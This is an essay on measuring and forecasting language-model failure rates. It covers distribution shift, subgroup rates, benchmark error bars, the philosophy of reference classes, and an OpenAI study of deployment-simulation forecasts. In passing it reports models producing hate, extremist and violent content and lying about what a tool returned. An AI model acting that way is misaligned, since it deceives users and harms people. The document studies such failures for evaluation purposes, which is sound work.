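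Even a perfect sample of last month's conversations may not represent next month's. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, sorted WildChat's English prompts into 12 periods between April 2023 and May 2024. They trained small models on prompts from earlier periods and compared them with models whose training data also included later prompts. In one comparison, a model trained on the first few periods lost 53% of the time and tied 15% on prompts from a later period. The experiment shows that prompts can change enough within a year to affect how well a model performs, though it measured the effect of outdated training data rather than the failure rate of a finished product.

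Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, although OpenAI's updates to the models' instructions may explain part of this. They suggest sampling the most recent conversations. In their study of GPT-5.4, changes in the prompts alone would have made the forecast wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5. Reweighting can also correct for changes in the groups' shares.

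A harder problem is that a new model can change what people ask. Few people give a chatbot a week's work if they know it can't do it, so old conversations contain few such requests. Those requests may become common once a more capable model is released, and they may lead to new failures. Williams and colleagues accept that their results, which come from a series of fairly similar models, do not show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what models can do.

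Early users can provide some of the missing prompts. When OpenAI simulated internal use of GPT-5.6 Sol, it took some prefixes from employees already using a nearly finished version. A limited public trial could provide prompts from outside users, though the people who join may not be typical either.

Critics can also object that outsiders cannot check a rate based on private conversations. Williams and colleagues registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, so they could not improve the forecasts afterward. But outsiders could not have checked the underlying counts. The researchers themselves discovered that they had entered one of GPT-5.2's failure rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and they corrected and disclosed the mistake, which had favored their method. Checks after release also require the developer to keep measuring in the same way. OpenAI said it could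 not fairly test its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had since changed the simulation pipeline. Outside researchers can run their own simulations on public conversations such as WildChat, but the results are less accurate.

The last objection is that even with a perfect sample, an average over all use can hide a group that the model serves badly. Suppose 1% of messages are in a language the model handles poorly. The old model fails on 10% of these messages and 0.2% of the rest, for an overall rate of 0.30%. The new model fails on 20% of them and 0.1% of the rest. The failure rate for speakers of that language has doubled, but the overall rate is still 0.30%. A group that sends few messages has little influence on the average, however many people belong to it.

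Prompts differ a great deal between groups of users. Seegmiller and Preum compared prompts using a similarity score on which values near 0 indicate large differences. The score averaged 0.54 between time periods but only 0.05 between places such as California, Paris and Tokyo, even though all the prompts were in English. They also grouped users by when they started using the chatbot and how heavily they used it, then compared small models trained on one group with models trained on another. On the second group's prompts, the models trained on the first group lost 88% of the comparisons on average.

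Supporters of representative testing can reply that evaluators should publish the failure rate for each important group alongside the overall rate. Stratified sampling makes this practical by letting evaluators draw enough prompts from a small group to measure its rate well. OpenAI already tests some protections for users under 18 separately, but it uses difficult prompts and warns that the results do not show how often failures occur in typical use. Parents therefore still lack the rate most useful to them.

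Evaluators also need to know who belongs to each group. They can usually recognize a language from the prompt, but age or disability may not show in the text, and OpenAI removes account-linked identifiers before it analyzes conversations. The study has no conversations to sample from people who have opted out of sharing their data.

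## The case for treating test questions as a sample of similar questions

Many tests contain few prompts that users would ever send. GPQA-Diamond, for example, has 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People use a model's score on it to judge how the model would handle other difficult science questions. Some statisticians therefore treat a test's questions as a random sample from a larger population of similar questions, called a superpopulation. On this view, evaluators should estimate the model's failure rate on that population and report how uncertain the estimate is.

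*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) proposed that evaluators treat a test's questions as a random sample from a "hypothetical, infinite, unseen" superpopulation of questions. They could then draw conclusions about the skill the test is meant to measure, as well as about its particular questions.

Psychologists faced the same problem when they tested people on a particular set of words and then drew conclusions about language in general, although other words might have given a different result. In 1973, Herbert Clark called this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) applies the same criticism to tests of language models.

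### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, 2026), by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed questions of one test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the similar questions the test could have contained. When every answer is either right or wrong, the failure rate is 100% minus the accuracy, so the same distinction applies to failure rates.

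The share of correct answers can serve as an estimate of both quantities, but its uncertainty differs. Suppose a test has n questions and a model answers each one K times. Let x be the model's chance of answering a given question correctly. Let W be the average of x(1−x), which measures how much the model's answers to the same question vary, and let B be the variance of x from one question to another. The squared standard error is then

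W/(nK) for benchmark accuracy, and B/n + W/(nK) for generalized accuracy.

The extra term, B/n, reflects the chance that a different set of questions would have been easier or harder. Repeating the same questions reduces W/(nK) but not B/n, which falls only when evaluators add questions. With one answer per question, the two terms sum to r(1−r)/n, so the usual formula, √(r(1−r)/n), gives the right error for generalized accuracy but too large an error for benchmark accuracy.

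*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation* (Ye, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a model always gets half the questions right and the other half wrong. Every run of the test gives exactly 50%, so there is no uncertainty about benchmark accuracy. But if the test has 200 questions, the 95% confidence interval for generalized accuracy runs from about 43% to 57%, because another 200 similar questions might include more or fewer that the model can answer.

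In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models 99 recent LeetCode programming problems, with five attempts at each problem under each of two prompts. On average, a model either passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Treating the 495 attempts under one prompt as independent would give an interval about half as wide as it should be for new problems, and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed 99. For the median model, unlimited repeats would narrow the correct interval for new problems by only 14%.

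### When a difference holds only for the fixed questions

Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In an invented example, models A and B each answer a 100-question test ten times. The table shows how often they fail on each kind of question.

| Number of questions | Model A's failure rate | Model B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 10% |
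| 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 25 | 10% | 50% |
| 15 | 50% | 10% |
| All 100 | 24% | 28% |

Model A's overall failure rate is 4 percentage points lower than Model B's. On the fixed 100 questions, the typical error in this difference is 1.6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9 to 7.1 points, which excludes zero, so the difference is statistically significant. For the wider population of similar questions, the typical error is 2.9 points and the interval runs from −1.8 to 9.8. That interval includes negative values, so Model B might be better on similar questions.

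Model A leads because the test contains 25 questions that suit it and only 15 that suit B. Even if the population contained equal numbers of each, a random sample of 40 such questions would split at least this unevenly about 15% of the time. More repeats would not establish which model is better in the population, because even with unlimited answers to the same 100 questions, the interval for the difference would run from −0.9 to 8.9 points. According to a formula Miller gives, evaluators would need about 430 questions, again with ten answers each, for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points.

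These calculations compare the two models question by question, which usually reduces the error because models tend to fail the same questions. Comparing only the two overall rates would give a typical error of 4.1 points instead of 2.9. The calculations also assume that errors follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that intervals based on this assumption can be unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, so an evaluator with a small test should use other methods.

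Ye recommends the interval for fixed questions when evaluators want to compare models on a published test or audit a fixed collection of items. Evaluators need the wider interval when the questions represent a larger population of tasks. A company choosing a programming assistant usually needs the wider interval, because its programmers will use the assistant on new problems.

### Mixed models

Evaluators can estimate generalized accuracy with a generalized linear mixed model, or GLMM, which estimates how capable the AI models are and how hard the questions are at the same time. In a simple version, the chance p that model m answers question i correctly satisfies

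ln(p/(1−p)) = a_m + b_i

Here a_m is the model effect, which is higher for more capable models, and b_i is the question effect, which is higher for easier questions. The method is called "mixed" because it combines fixed and random effects. The model effects are fixed because evaluators chose those particular models to compare. The analyst treats the question effects as random draws from a population, usually one with a bell-shaped distribution.

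Suppose a model has an effect of 1.4. On a question of average difficulty, with an effect of 0, its chance of success is about 80%. On a harder question, with an effect of −2, the chance falls to 35%. Generalized accuracy is the average of these chances over the distribution of question effects. If the effects have a standard deviation of 2, generalized accuracy is about 70%, lower than the model's 80% on an average question.

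Keller and colleagues tested this approach on 22 leading models and three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond; BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks; and Global-MMLU Lite, which tests knowledge in several languages. According to NIST, the GLMM's estimates of generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond were similar to those from simpler methods but had narrower confidence intervals. The gain in precision depends on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of question effects. Evaluators can check some of these against the data.

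The question effects also showed that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were harder for the models than its physics and biology questions, so the overall score depends on how many chemistry questions the test contains. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models, so an evaluator who used those labels to choose harder questions might not produce a harder test.

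A GLMM can also separate variance between questions (how much a model's performance differs from one question to another) from variance within them (how inconsistent it is when it answers the same question repeatedly). A set of the tested models scored about 83% on average on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks: "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each individual question more consistently in "Penguins in a Table" than in "Formal Fallacies", but their performance varied more from one question to another.

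The difference matters to someone who can ask a question more than once. Imagine one task on which a model always answers 83% of the questions correctly and always fails on the rest, and another on which it has an 83% chance of success on every question. Asking three times and taking the majority answer would leave accuracy at 83% on the first task but raise it to about 92% on the second. (The NIST tasks were less extreme than this.)

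Differences between questions are the main source of uncertainty on some tests but not on others. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applied a mixed model to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance in the estimated score. On a safety test graded by language models, the choice of grader and its interactions with the replies and prompts accounted for 73%. An interval that allowed only for the choice of questions would be far too narrow for that safety test.

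### Which population did the questions come from?

All these calculations treat the questions as a random sample, but evaluators rarely choose them that way. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined set of tasks, and only 7.0% relied on it entirely. Another 12.3% took all their questions from whatever datasets were readily available. Such choices can bias a test in ways that its users don't notice. For instance, students take the AIME mathematics exam without calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score would therefore not predict how well it handles problems with larger numbers.

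Siska, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this objection in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*. They analyzed the results of 8 to 14 models on each of four benchmarks, which covered logical inference, common sense and summarization. To check whether results on different prompts were related, they shuffled each model's results among the prompts, which kept the model's average the same but removed any pattern it shared with other models. By several measures, different prompts had more similar patterns of passes and failures across models in the real data than in the shuffled data. In the logical inference test, the similarities seemed to come from shared weaknesses, such as poor arithmetic, rather than from similar wording.

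If some questions are harder than others for every model, this correlation will appear even in a random sample of questions, so it does not by itself show that the sample is unrepresentative. The question effects in a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) already account for it.

Siska and colleagues' argument about weights is more damaging. A simple average gives every prompt the same weight, which is right only if the test contains each kind of prompt in the same proportion as the population. When they gave the prompts 100,000 sets of random weights, accuracy changed by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks and up to 3% on the fourth. Much of this spread could be sampling error, because random weights have nearly the same effect as drawing a new sample of questions. With 1,200 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the most extreme of 100,000 new samples would differ from the average by about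 6 percentage points. Weights based on groups of related prompts also moved some models by as many as five places in the rankings. Siska and colleagues concluded that "there is no universally correct distribution of interest", because the right one depends on what each user does with the model.

Even questions written to resemble each other can come from different populations. To build GSM-Symbolic, researchers turned 100 school mathematics problems into templates and produced 50 variants of each by changing the names and numbers. Models did worse on the variants, which the researchers took as evidence that the models could not really reason. When Długosz and colleagues reanalyzed 20 of the models with a generalized linear mixed model, only eight showed a statistically significant change. The variants also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, and accounting for this made the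 change no longer significant for four of the eight. Models without a significant change may still have done modestly worse, because a test with only 100 templates could miss a drop of that size.

### Declaring a population and sampling from it

Zhou, Wen and colleagues used the newest LeetCode problems available instead of sampling from a defined population. They acknowledged that treating these problems as a random sample was an idealization, and reported intervals both for new problems and for the fixed set.

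Another response is to sample from a real population instead of an imaginary one. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, treat a complete collection, such as all the customer-support conversations a system handled in a given period, as a finite population. Evaluators draw a probability sample, in which every conversation has a known, nonzero chance of selection, and weight the results to correct for unequal chances. The confidence interval describes how much the estimate would vary if they drew the sample again. Because they drew it at random, they need no assumption about where the conversations came from, but their conclusions apply only to that collection.

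Kawano and colleagues showed how a non-random sample can bias results, using a dataset of conversations in which users had rated every reply. They selected rejected replies at about twice the rate of other replies, then analyzed the sample as if it were random. Collecting more ratings did not remove the bias, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time. Human reviewers can introduce a similar bias if they mostly read conversations that users complained about.

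Evaluators can also state several populations in advance and report a result for each. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) does this for 15 models on MMLU's 57 subjects. The first population weights every subject equally, the second weights subjects by their number of questions, and the third gives extra weight to science and other quantitative subjects. Changing the weights changed the models' scores but not their ranking. The gap between the top two models ranged from 9.8 to 10.7 percentage points.

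Once evaluators have declared a population, they can use statistics to estimate how precisely they have measured its failure rate, but not to determine whether they chose the right population. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 29% of OpenAI's about 65 difficult conversations about gore. If those conversations are a random sample of the ones OpenAI's selection process would produce, the 95% interval for the failure rate is roughly 18% to 40%. That interval does not apply to ordinary conversations about gore.

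## The case for using the most specific group of prompts

Even a precise failure rate for a well-chosen population of prompts can be a poor guide to one prompt in it. A parent who asks a chatbot in Spanish how much paracetamol to give a small child wants to know how likely that reply is to be wrong. The failure rate across all uses averages the parent's question with millions of requests for recipes and emails. Several philosophers of probability would use the rate for the most specific group of similar questions for which enough is known to estimate it.

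### Venn and Reichenbach

Venn (1866), in *The logic of chance*, held that probability concerns what happens over a long series of similar cases. To apply probability to one person, we first have to choose a series. In a later edition he imagined John Smith, a 30-year-old man who lives in India and has cancer. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men of that age will live another year, as will 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. All three figures can be correct, and Smith belongs to all three groups.

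When one group lies inside another, Venn preferred the narrower one, because its members resemble Smith in more ways. He stopped narrowing only because, in practice, a very narrow group has too few members to give a stable average. He advised dropping one attribute after another until the gain in members no longer made up for the loss in likeness to Smith.

Hans Reichenbach turned this advice into a rule in *The Theory of Probability* (1949). For a single case, he recommended using "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". He thought that, strictly, only classes have probabilities, so he called the number for a single case a "weight", a substitute for a probability. Salmon, in *Statistical Explanation* (1971), pointed out that narrowness and reliability usually conflict. Reichenbach knew this and left the balance to practical judgment.

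To see the difficulty, suppose the parent sends the question on a Tuesday and says that the child weighs 14 kilograms. The table gives invented results for five groups of prompts that contain this question, each a subset of the one above it. The last column gives the typical sampling error.

| Group | Prompts tested | Failures | Failure rate | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive prompts | 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 0.2 |
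| Questions about drug doses | 4,000 | 240 | 6% | 0.4 |
| Dose questions in Spanish | 400 | 48 | 12% | 1.6 |
| The same, sent on a Tuesday | 57 | 7 | 12.3% | 4.3 |
| The same, about a child of 14 kg | 2 | 0 | 0% | – |

The last group is clearly too small, because after two tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the true rate is 78%. Reichenbach's rule does not determine whether 57 tests are enough. An evaluator who accepts an error of four points would use the Tuesday rate, while one who wants an error below two points would use the rate for all 400 Spanish questions. The two rates are close, but chance could easily have produced 4 or 10 failures on the Tuesday questions instead of 7, which would have made the rate 7% or 18%.

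The rule can also produce weights that contradict each other. Hempel (1968), in *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, noted that the narrowest class with good data may differ from one outcome to another, so the weights need not add up as probabilities must. Suppose the evaluator had recorded the language only when the model gave too high a dose, which happened on 7% of Spanish dose questions. For wrong doses of any kind, the narrowest group with data would be all dose questions, where the rate is 6%. The model would then have a 7% chance of giving the parent too high a dose but only a 6% chance of giving a wrong dose at all.

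### Two true arguments with opposite conclusions

Carl Hempel came to reference classes through the study of scientific explanation. On his account, a statistical explanation combines a general rate with a fact about the case to show that the outcome was very likely. For example, a patient's quick recovery from an infection is explained by the fact that he took penicillin and that nearly all patients who take it recover quickly.

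Hempel saw that such arguments can conflict even when their premises are all true. In his example, a man named Jones has caught the malaria parasite. Suppose 90% of people with the parasite develop malaria. Jones also inherited the sickle-cell gene from one parent. This gives strong protection, and 95% of people with this inheritance do not develop malaria. One would conclude from the first rate that Jones will very probably fall ill, and from the second that he very probably won't.

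A doctor could cite the parasite to explain why Jones fell ill, or the gene to explain why he stayed well. Hempel objected that an explanation shows why an outcome was likely, and the doctor's knowledge can't have made both outcomes likely. Laws without exceptions don't cause this problem, because if everyone with the parasite fell ill and nobody with the gene did, Jones could not have both.

### The requirement of maximal specificity

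Hempel's solution, which he set out in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), was to judge each argument against everything that a person or a science accepts at the time. He called this body of accepted statements K. Take an argument that case i will have outcome G, because i belongs to class F and P(G | F) = r, where r is close to 1. In the 1968 version, the argument counts as an explanation relative to K only if it meets this condition:

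For every class F₁ that, according to K, lies inside F and contains i, K also includes the rate P(G | F₁) = r.

Hempel made an exception for rates that follow from probability theory alone. For example, 100% of infected people who develop malaria develop malaria, but that fact should not disqualify every argument about infected people in general.

Jones is infected and has the protective gene. Hempel supposed that 95% of such people stay well, the same rate as for everyone with the gene. The argument from the parasite fails because it uses a 90% rate of illness, although K includes a narrower class with a rate of 5%. The argument from the gene passes because narrowing its class to infected people leaves the rate unchanged. Hempel thus allowed a broad class as long as the narrower classes that contain the case have the same rate.

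Hempel's condition rules out applying the 6% rate for all dose questions to the parent's question once the evaluator knows that the Spanish ones fail 12% of the time. The measured Tuesday rate of 12.3% does not rule out the 12% rate, because the condition concerns underlying rates, and a gap of 0.3 points among 57 prompts is no evidence that those differ.

Because the condition depends on K, two people can correctly use different rates for the same prompt. An evaluator whose records do not include language has no reason to reject the 6% rate, but a colleague who has sorted the results by language does. Hempel's K includes whatever people accept as true, which may be mistaken, so a rate can meet the condition and still be wrong.

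### Why Hempel revised the requirement

Hempel's colleague Richard Grandy found that two conflicting arguments could both pass the original test. His example used abstract symbols, but it also works with prompts. Imagine 91 prompts, of which 9 fail. Of the 82 that succeed, 1 is in Spanish and 81 are not. Now define two odd groups:

- Prompts that are in Spanish or fail. There are 10 of these, and 90% fail.
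- Prompts that are not in Spanish or fail. There are 90 of these, and 90% succeed.

Any prompt in both groups must be one of the 9 failures. The only narrower class in K is therefore the class of failures, and Hempel's exception covers its 100% failure rate. Both arguments pass, even though one makes failure very likely and the other makes success very likely.

A second complaint, from Gerald Massey, was that the original condition required far too much knowledge. To use the 12% rate, the evaluator would need to know the failure rate for Spanish dose questions sent from phones, for those with a spelling mistake, and for every other combination of features that the parent's question is known to have.

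Hempel answered both objections with a new condition. He excluded any description that settles the outcome, such as "prompts that fail", and considered only the case's features for which K includes a rate. The argument's rate must match the rate in every narrower class defined by such a feature. It must also match the rate for each of the most specific descriptions that combine these features, even if that description lies outside the argument's own class. In Grandy's example, combining the two odd groups gives a description that settles the outcome, so each group counts as a most specific description by itself. Their failure rates are 90% and 10%, so neither argument passes.

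The new condition can still rule out a broad rate that happens to equal the most specific one. Suppose a model answers 95% of dose questions correctly, but only 10% of those that come with a photograph of a prescription. If the user also types the drug's name, the rate returns to 95%. The broad rate is then correct for questions with both a photograph and a typed name, but it does not explain the model's success because it leaves out the photograph, which usually makes the model fail, and the typed name, which prevents that failure.

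### Explaining a failure and predicting one

The requirement of total evidence is the philosophical principle that people should base a probability on everything they know. In a 1962 essay, Hempel described maximal specificity as a "rough substitute" for this requirement, because nobody can calculate a probability from everything they know. In 1968 he concluded that he had confused two questions: how strongly someone should believe that an event happened or will happen, and whether their knowledge contains a good explanation of it.

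The two questions can have very different answers. A developer who asks why the model gave the parent a good answer already knows that it did, so the probability of a good answer on the total evidence is 100%. An explanation might cite the model's success on 88% of Spanish dose questions. The 88% measures how strongly this fact supports the outcome, and knowing the outcome does not change it.

This distinction limits what Hempel's work can establish about predicting failures. He held that the requirement of total evidence governs prediction, and he regarded Reichenbach's rule as a version of it. Maximal specificity is still a sensible check on a prediction, because ignoring a known difference between groups means ignoring evidence, but Hempel did not offer it as a rule for choosing failure rates. His account of explanation would also seldom apply to failures. It requires a rate close to 100%,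 so it would not cover failures in a group with a 12% failure rate.

### How narrow a group can be

If narrower groups are always better, the best group would contain a single prompt. W. C. Humphreys raised a similar problem for Hempel's account of statistical explanation. Almost any case belongs to some tiny group. In a group of four, for example, the rate can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, never 95%, so hardly any statistical explanation would be acceptable.

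Hempel replied that a statistical law concerns a kind of event that could recur any number of times. A list of particular individuals is not such a kind, so a group defined by a list is not a proper reference class. On this view, "dose questions in Spanish" is a proper reference class, but "the four dose questions that Ana sent last week" is not.

The exact wording of a prompt does define a repeatable kind, because anyone can send it again. An evaluator can send the parent's exact question a hundred times, as Broadwater did with other prompts, whereas a doctor cannot infect Jones a hundred times to see how often he falls ill. If the model and its settings stay the same, the resulting rate is more specific than any in the table. It has limited use for the parent, though, because whoever grades the replies has to know the correct dose and could simply tell the parent. A developer also cannot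 measure such a rate in advance for every wording that parents might use.

### Salmon's correction

Wesley Salmon agreed that people should narrow a class when doing so changes the rate, but he objected to narrowing it for any other reason. One of his examples is a man whose cold clears up within a week after he takes vitamin C. Nearly all colds do so after people take vitamin C, so the argument meets at least the original form of Hempel's condition. But nearly all other colds also clear up within a week. The class of people who took vitamin C is therefore too narrow, because taking it makes no difference to the rate.

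Salmon therefore reversed Reichenbach's emphasis and recommended the broadest homogeneous class that contains the case. A class is homogeneous if no relevant feature divides it into parts with different rates. In modern notation, a feature C is statistically relevant to an outcome B within a class A if

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A).

For the invented dose questions, the failure rate is 12% in Spanish and 6% overall, so language is relevant. Among the Spanish questions, the day of the week does not appear to be relevant. Salmon would therefore combine all seven days and use 12%, with a typical error of 1.6 points. Splitting the results by day would have no benefit and would raise the typical error to 4.3 points, because each estimate would leave out most of the data.

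His rule can also justify making a group larger. Suppose 300 dose questions in Portuguese also have a 12% failure rate, and the evaluator has good reason to think the two languages cause the same difficulty. Combining the two groups would reduce the typical error to 1.2 points. Similar measured rates alone would be a weak reason to combine them, since groups with different true rates can produce similar results by chance.

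The features that divide a class must not depend on the outcome. Otherwise no class with mixed outcomes would be homogeneous, because anyone could divide it into failures and successes. Salmon borrowed this condition from the mathematician Richard von Mises, who allowed people to select cases only in ways that did not use the outcome. Conversations that users flagged because of errors are not a proper reference class for the replies that contained those errors, because the flags depend on the outcome.

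Some features predict failure only because they accompany another feature. Suppose that 85% of dose questions from Mexico are in Spanish, and that both the Spanish questions and the rest fail at the same rates as they do elsewhere. Dose questions from Mexico will then fail about 11% of the time overall, so the country looks relevant. But Spanish dose questions fail 12% of the time whether or not they come from Mexico. In Salmon's terms, language "screens off" country from failure, so he would drop the country. An evaluator who grouped questions by country instead of language would give an English question from Mexico a failure rate of 11%, about twice the correct figure.

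### How much narrowing achieves

The benefit of a more specific rate depends on the decision. For example, a clinic might receive the 4,000 dose questions in the table and have enough staff to check 400 replies. It would catch about 24 of the 240 failures by choosing replies at random, but 48 by checking all the Spanish ones. If the clinic knew only the broad rate of 6%, it would have no reason to check some replies rather than others.

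For other decisions, the broad rate is enough. Venn noted that an insurer could charge everyone according to a broad average and still collect the right total in the long run, if the mix of customers stayed the same. Someone who wants only the total number of failures among 4,000 dose questions can likewise multiply 4,000 by 6%, as long as 10% of the questions are still in Spanish.

Salmon also proposed a measure of how far a class is from being homogeneous. It is 4σ², where σ² is the variance of the rates in its homogeneous parts, each weighted by its size. The measure is 0 for a homogeneous class. It reaches its maximum of 1 when half the cases always have the outcome and the other half never do. If Spanish and other dose questions are each homogeneous, with failure rates of 12% and 5.3%, then

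σ² = 0.1 × (0.12 − 0.06)² + 0.9 × (0.053 − 0.06)² ≈ 0.0004,

so the class of all dose questions scores only 0.0016. By this measure it is almost perfectly homogeneous, even though Spanish speakers get more than twice as many wrong answers per question. The measure suits outcomes that are common. For rare failures, an evaluator learns more by comparing the group rates directly.

Nobody can confirm that a group of prompts is truly homogeneous. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) points out that the requirement covers every possible way of dividing the data, so no finite amount of data and computation could verify it. Salmon accepted weaker standards for practical use. He called a class epistemically homogeneous if people know or suspect that it has parts with different rates but don't know which feature separates them. He called it practically homogeneous if they know the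 feature but checking it for each case would be too much trouble. For instance, an evaluator may know that dose questions about rare drugs fail more often but have no practical way to label every drug in the test. The 12% rate is then the best one available, and the evaluator should replace it when labeling becomes practical.

Evaluators need not return to a broad group when data are sparse, either. Thorn (2017) argued in *On the preference for more specific reference classes* that a precise rate for a broad class often justifies a precise estimate for a narrower class within it, and that the prediction can then use that estimate. An evaluator with only two tests of Tuesday questions about a child of 14 kilograms could use the results for the larger Spanish group to estimate the narrower group's rate at about 12%. Salmon's rule would not remove every conflict, because a prompt can belong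 to two equally broad homogeneous groups with different rates.

### Does the problem affect only frequencies?

Salmon thought choosing a class was a special difficulty for people who define probability as a frequency. He thought that under other definitions, a single event can have a probability without anyone first assigning it to a class. Hájek (2007) argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the main alternative definitions have versions of the same problem.

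On the classical view, a probability is the share of equally possible cases in which the event happens, so it depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. On the logical view, it is the degree to which some evidence supports a conclusion, so it varies with the evidence about the parent's question. On the propensity view, it is the tendency of a physical setup to produce an outcome, so it depends on what counts as the setup, which might be the model alone or the model with a Spanish question about doses. Salmon had already written that his remarks on reference classes applied equally to propensities.

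On the subjective view, a probability is a person's degree of belief, so the parent can have one about this reply without mentioning any group. The most permissive version requires only that the parent's beliefs be consistent with each other, so the parent could be 90% sure of a failure, or 0.001% sure, without making any mistake. Hájek called accounts like this "no-theory" theories because they don't explain why anyone should let probabilities guide their decisions. A stricter version might require beliefs to match known frequencies, but then it has to specify the group whose frequency counts.

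Hájek's proposal was to treat conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, as the basic notion. Textbooks usually start with unconditional probabilities and define the conditional kind from them:

P(failure | Spanish dose question) = P(failure and Spanish dose question) / P(Spanish dose question).

This definition requires the probability that a prompt will be a Spanish dose question. That depends on who is using the model, and before release there may be no good answer. Yet an evaluator can write 400 such questions and measure how often the model fails on them. The conditional failure rate makes sense without the unconditional probabilities, which supports Hájek's view that conditional probability is more basic than unconditional probability.

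If he is right, "the model's failure rate" is an incomplete expression, like "the distance to Madrid" without a starting point. The invented model's 0.33% in everyday use and 22.5% on a difficult test can then both be correct, because they are failure rates under different conditions. Even if people take an unqualified rate to mean the rate in ordinary use, the number still depends on whose use is meant, since ordinary use for a clinic with many Spanish-speaking patients is different from ordinary use for a software company.

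Once every probability is stated with its condition, nobody has to ask which one is the true probability of failure. The parent still has to decide which one to act on, and Hájek conceded that this question remains. The 12% rate may have come mostly from questions about adults. If doses for small children are harder to calculate, the evaluator never recorded a relevant feature of the parent's question, and the chance of a wrong answer could be well above 12%.

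## Whether failure rates on one set of prompts predict failure rates in use

People usually want to use a failure rate measured on one set of prompts to estimate the rate on another, such as the prompts a model will receive after its release. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI tested two ways of doing this. They forecast failure rates from deployment simulation, in which a new model responds to recent user conversations, and from OpenAI's challenging prompts, then compared both forecasts with the rates they measured after release.

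### What the researchers compared

The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 were with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 were with GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involve forbidden or unsafe content, such as harassment, and nine involve the model's conduct, such as lying about what a tool returned. They made one forecast for each kind of failure in each of the three releases after GPT-5, or 60 in total.

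The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, shortly before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. In its plain-language account, OpenAI calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts "pre-registered" without mentioning that the team revised them after the release.

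Simulation had two rivals. One was the assumption of no change, which predicts that the new model will fail as often as the previous one did in use. The other was OpenAI's set of challenging prompts, which covers nine of the eleven kinds of content. If a new model fails on more of these prompts than its predecessor, this method predicts that failures will also become more common in use. To predict an actual rate, the researchers fitted a line for each category:

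log q = α log x + β

Here x is the failure rate on challenging prompts and q is the failure rate in use. Each line is based on only three points, one for each earlier model.

### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

Simulation was much better than challenging prompts at predicting the direction of large changes. In the nine categories with challenging prompts, 13 of the 27 changes between one model and the next were by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these correctly, and challenging prompts 7. Neither method did much better than chance on the 14 smaller changes, where simulation was right 8 times and challenging prompts 9 times. Across all 20 categories, simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the large changes.

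The table shows three of the nine categories. Rates in use are per 100,000 replies.

| Category and prompts | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, in use | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Hate, challenging prompts | 11.7% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| Violent wrongdoing, in use | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Violent wrongdoing, challenging prompts | 1.8% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
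| Extremism, in use | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Extremism, challenging prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For hate, the failure rates on challenging prompts and in use rose and fell together, though not in proportion. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 failed about equally often in use, but GPT-5.1 failed on nearly three times as many challenging prompts. For violent wrongdoing (helping with violent crimes), the two rates moved in opposite directions every time.

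No model failed on any of the challenging prompts about extremism, so these prompts could not predict a change. Williams and colleagues counted this as a wrong prediction for all three releases, which is half of the challenging prompts' six misses. Without the extremism cases, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10. Counting the ties as misses is defensible, since a test that every model passes gives no warning of a change. But the extremism rates are uncertain, because 2.0 per 100,000 is only about four failures in a sample of 200,000 conversations.

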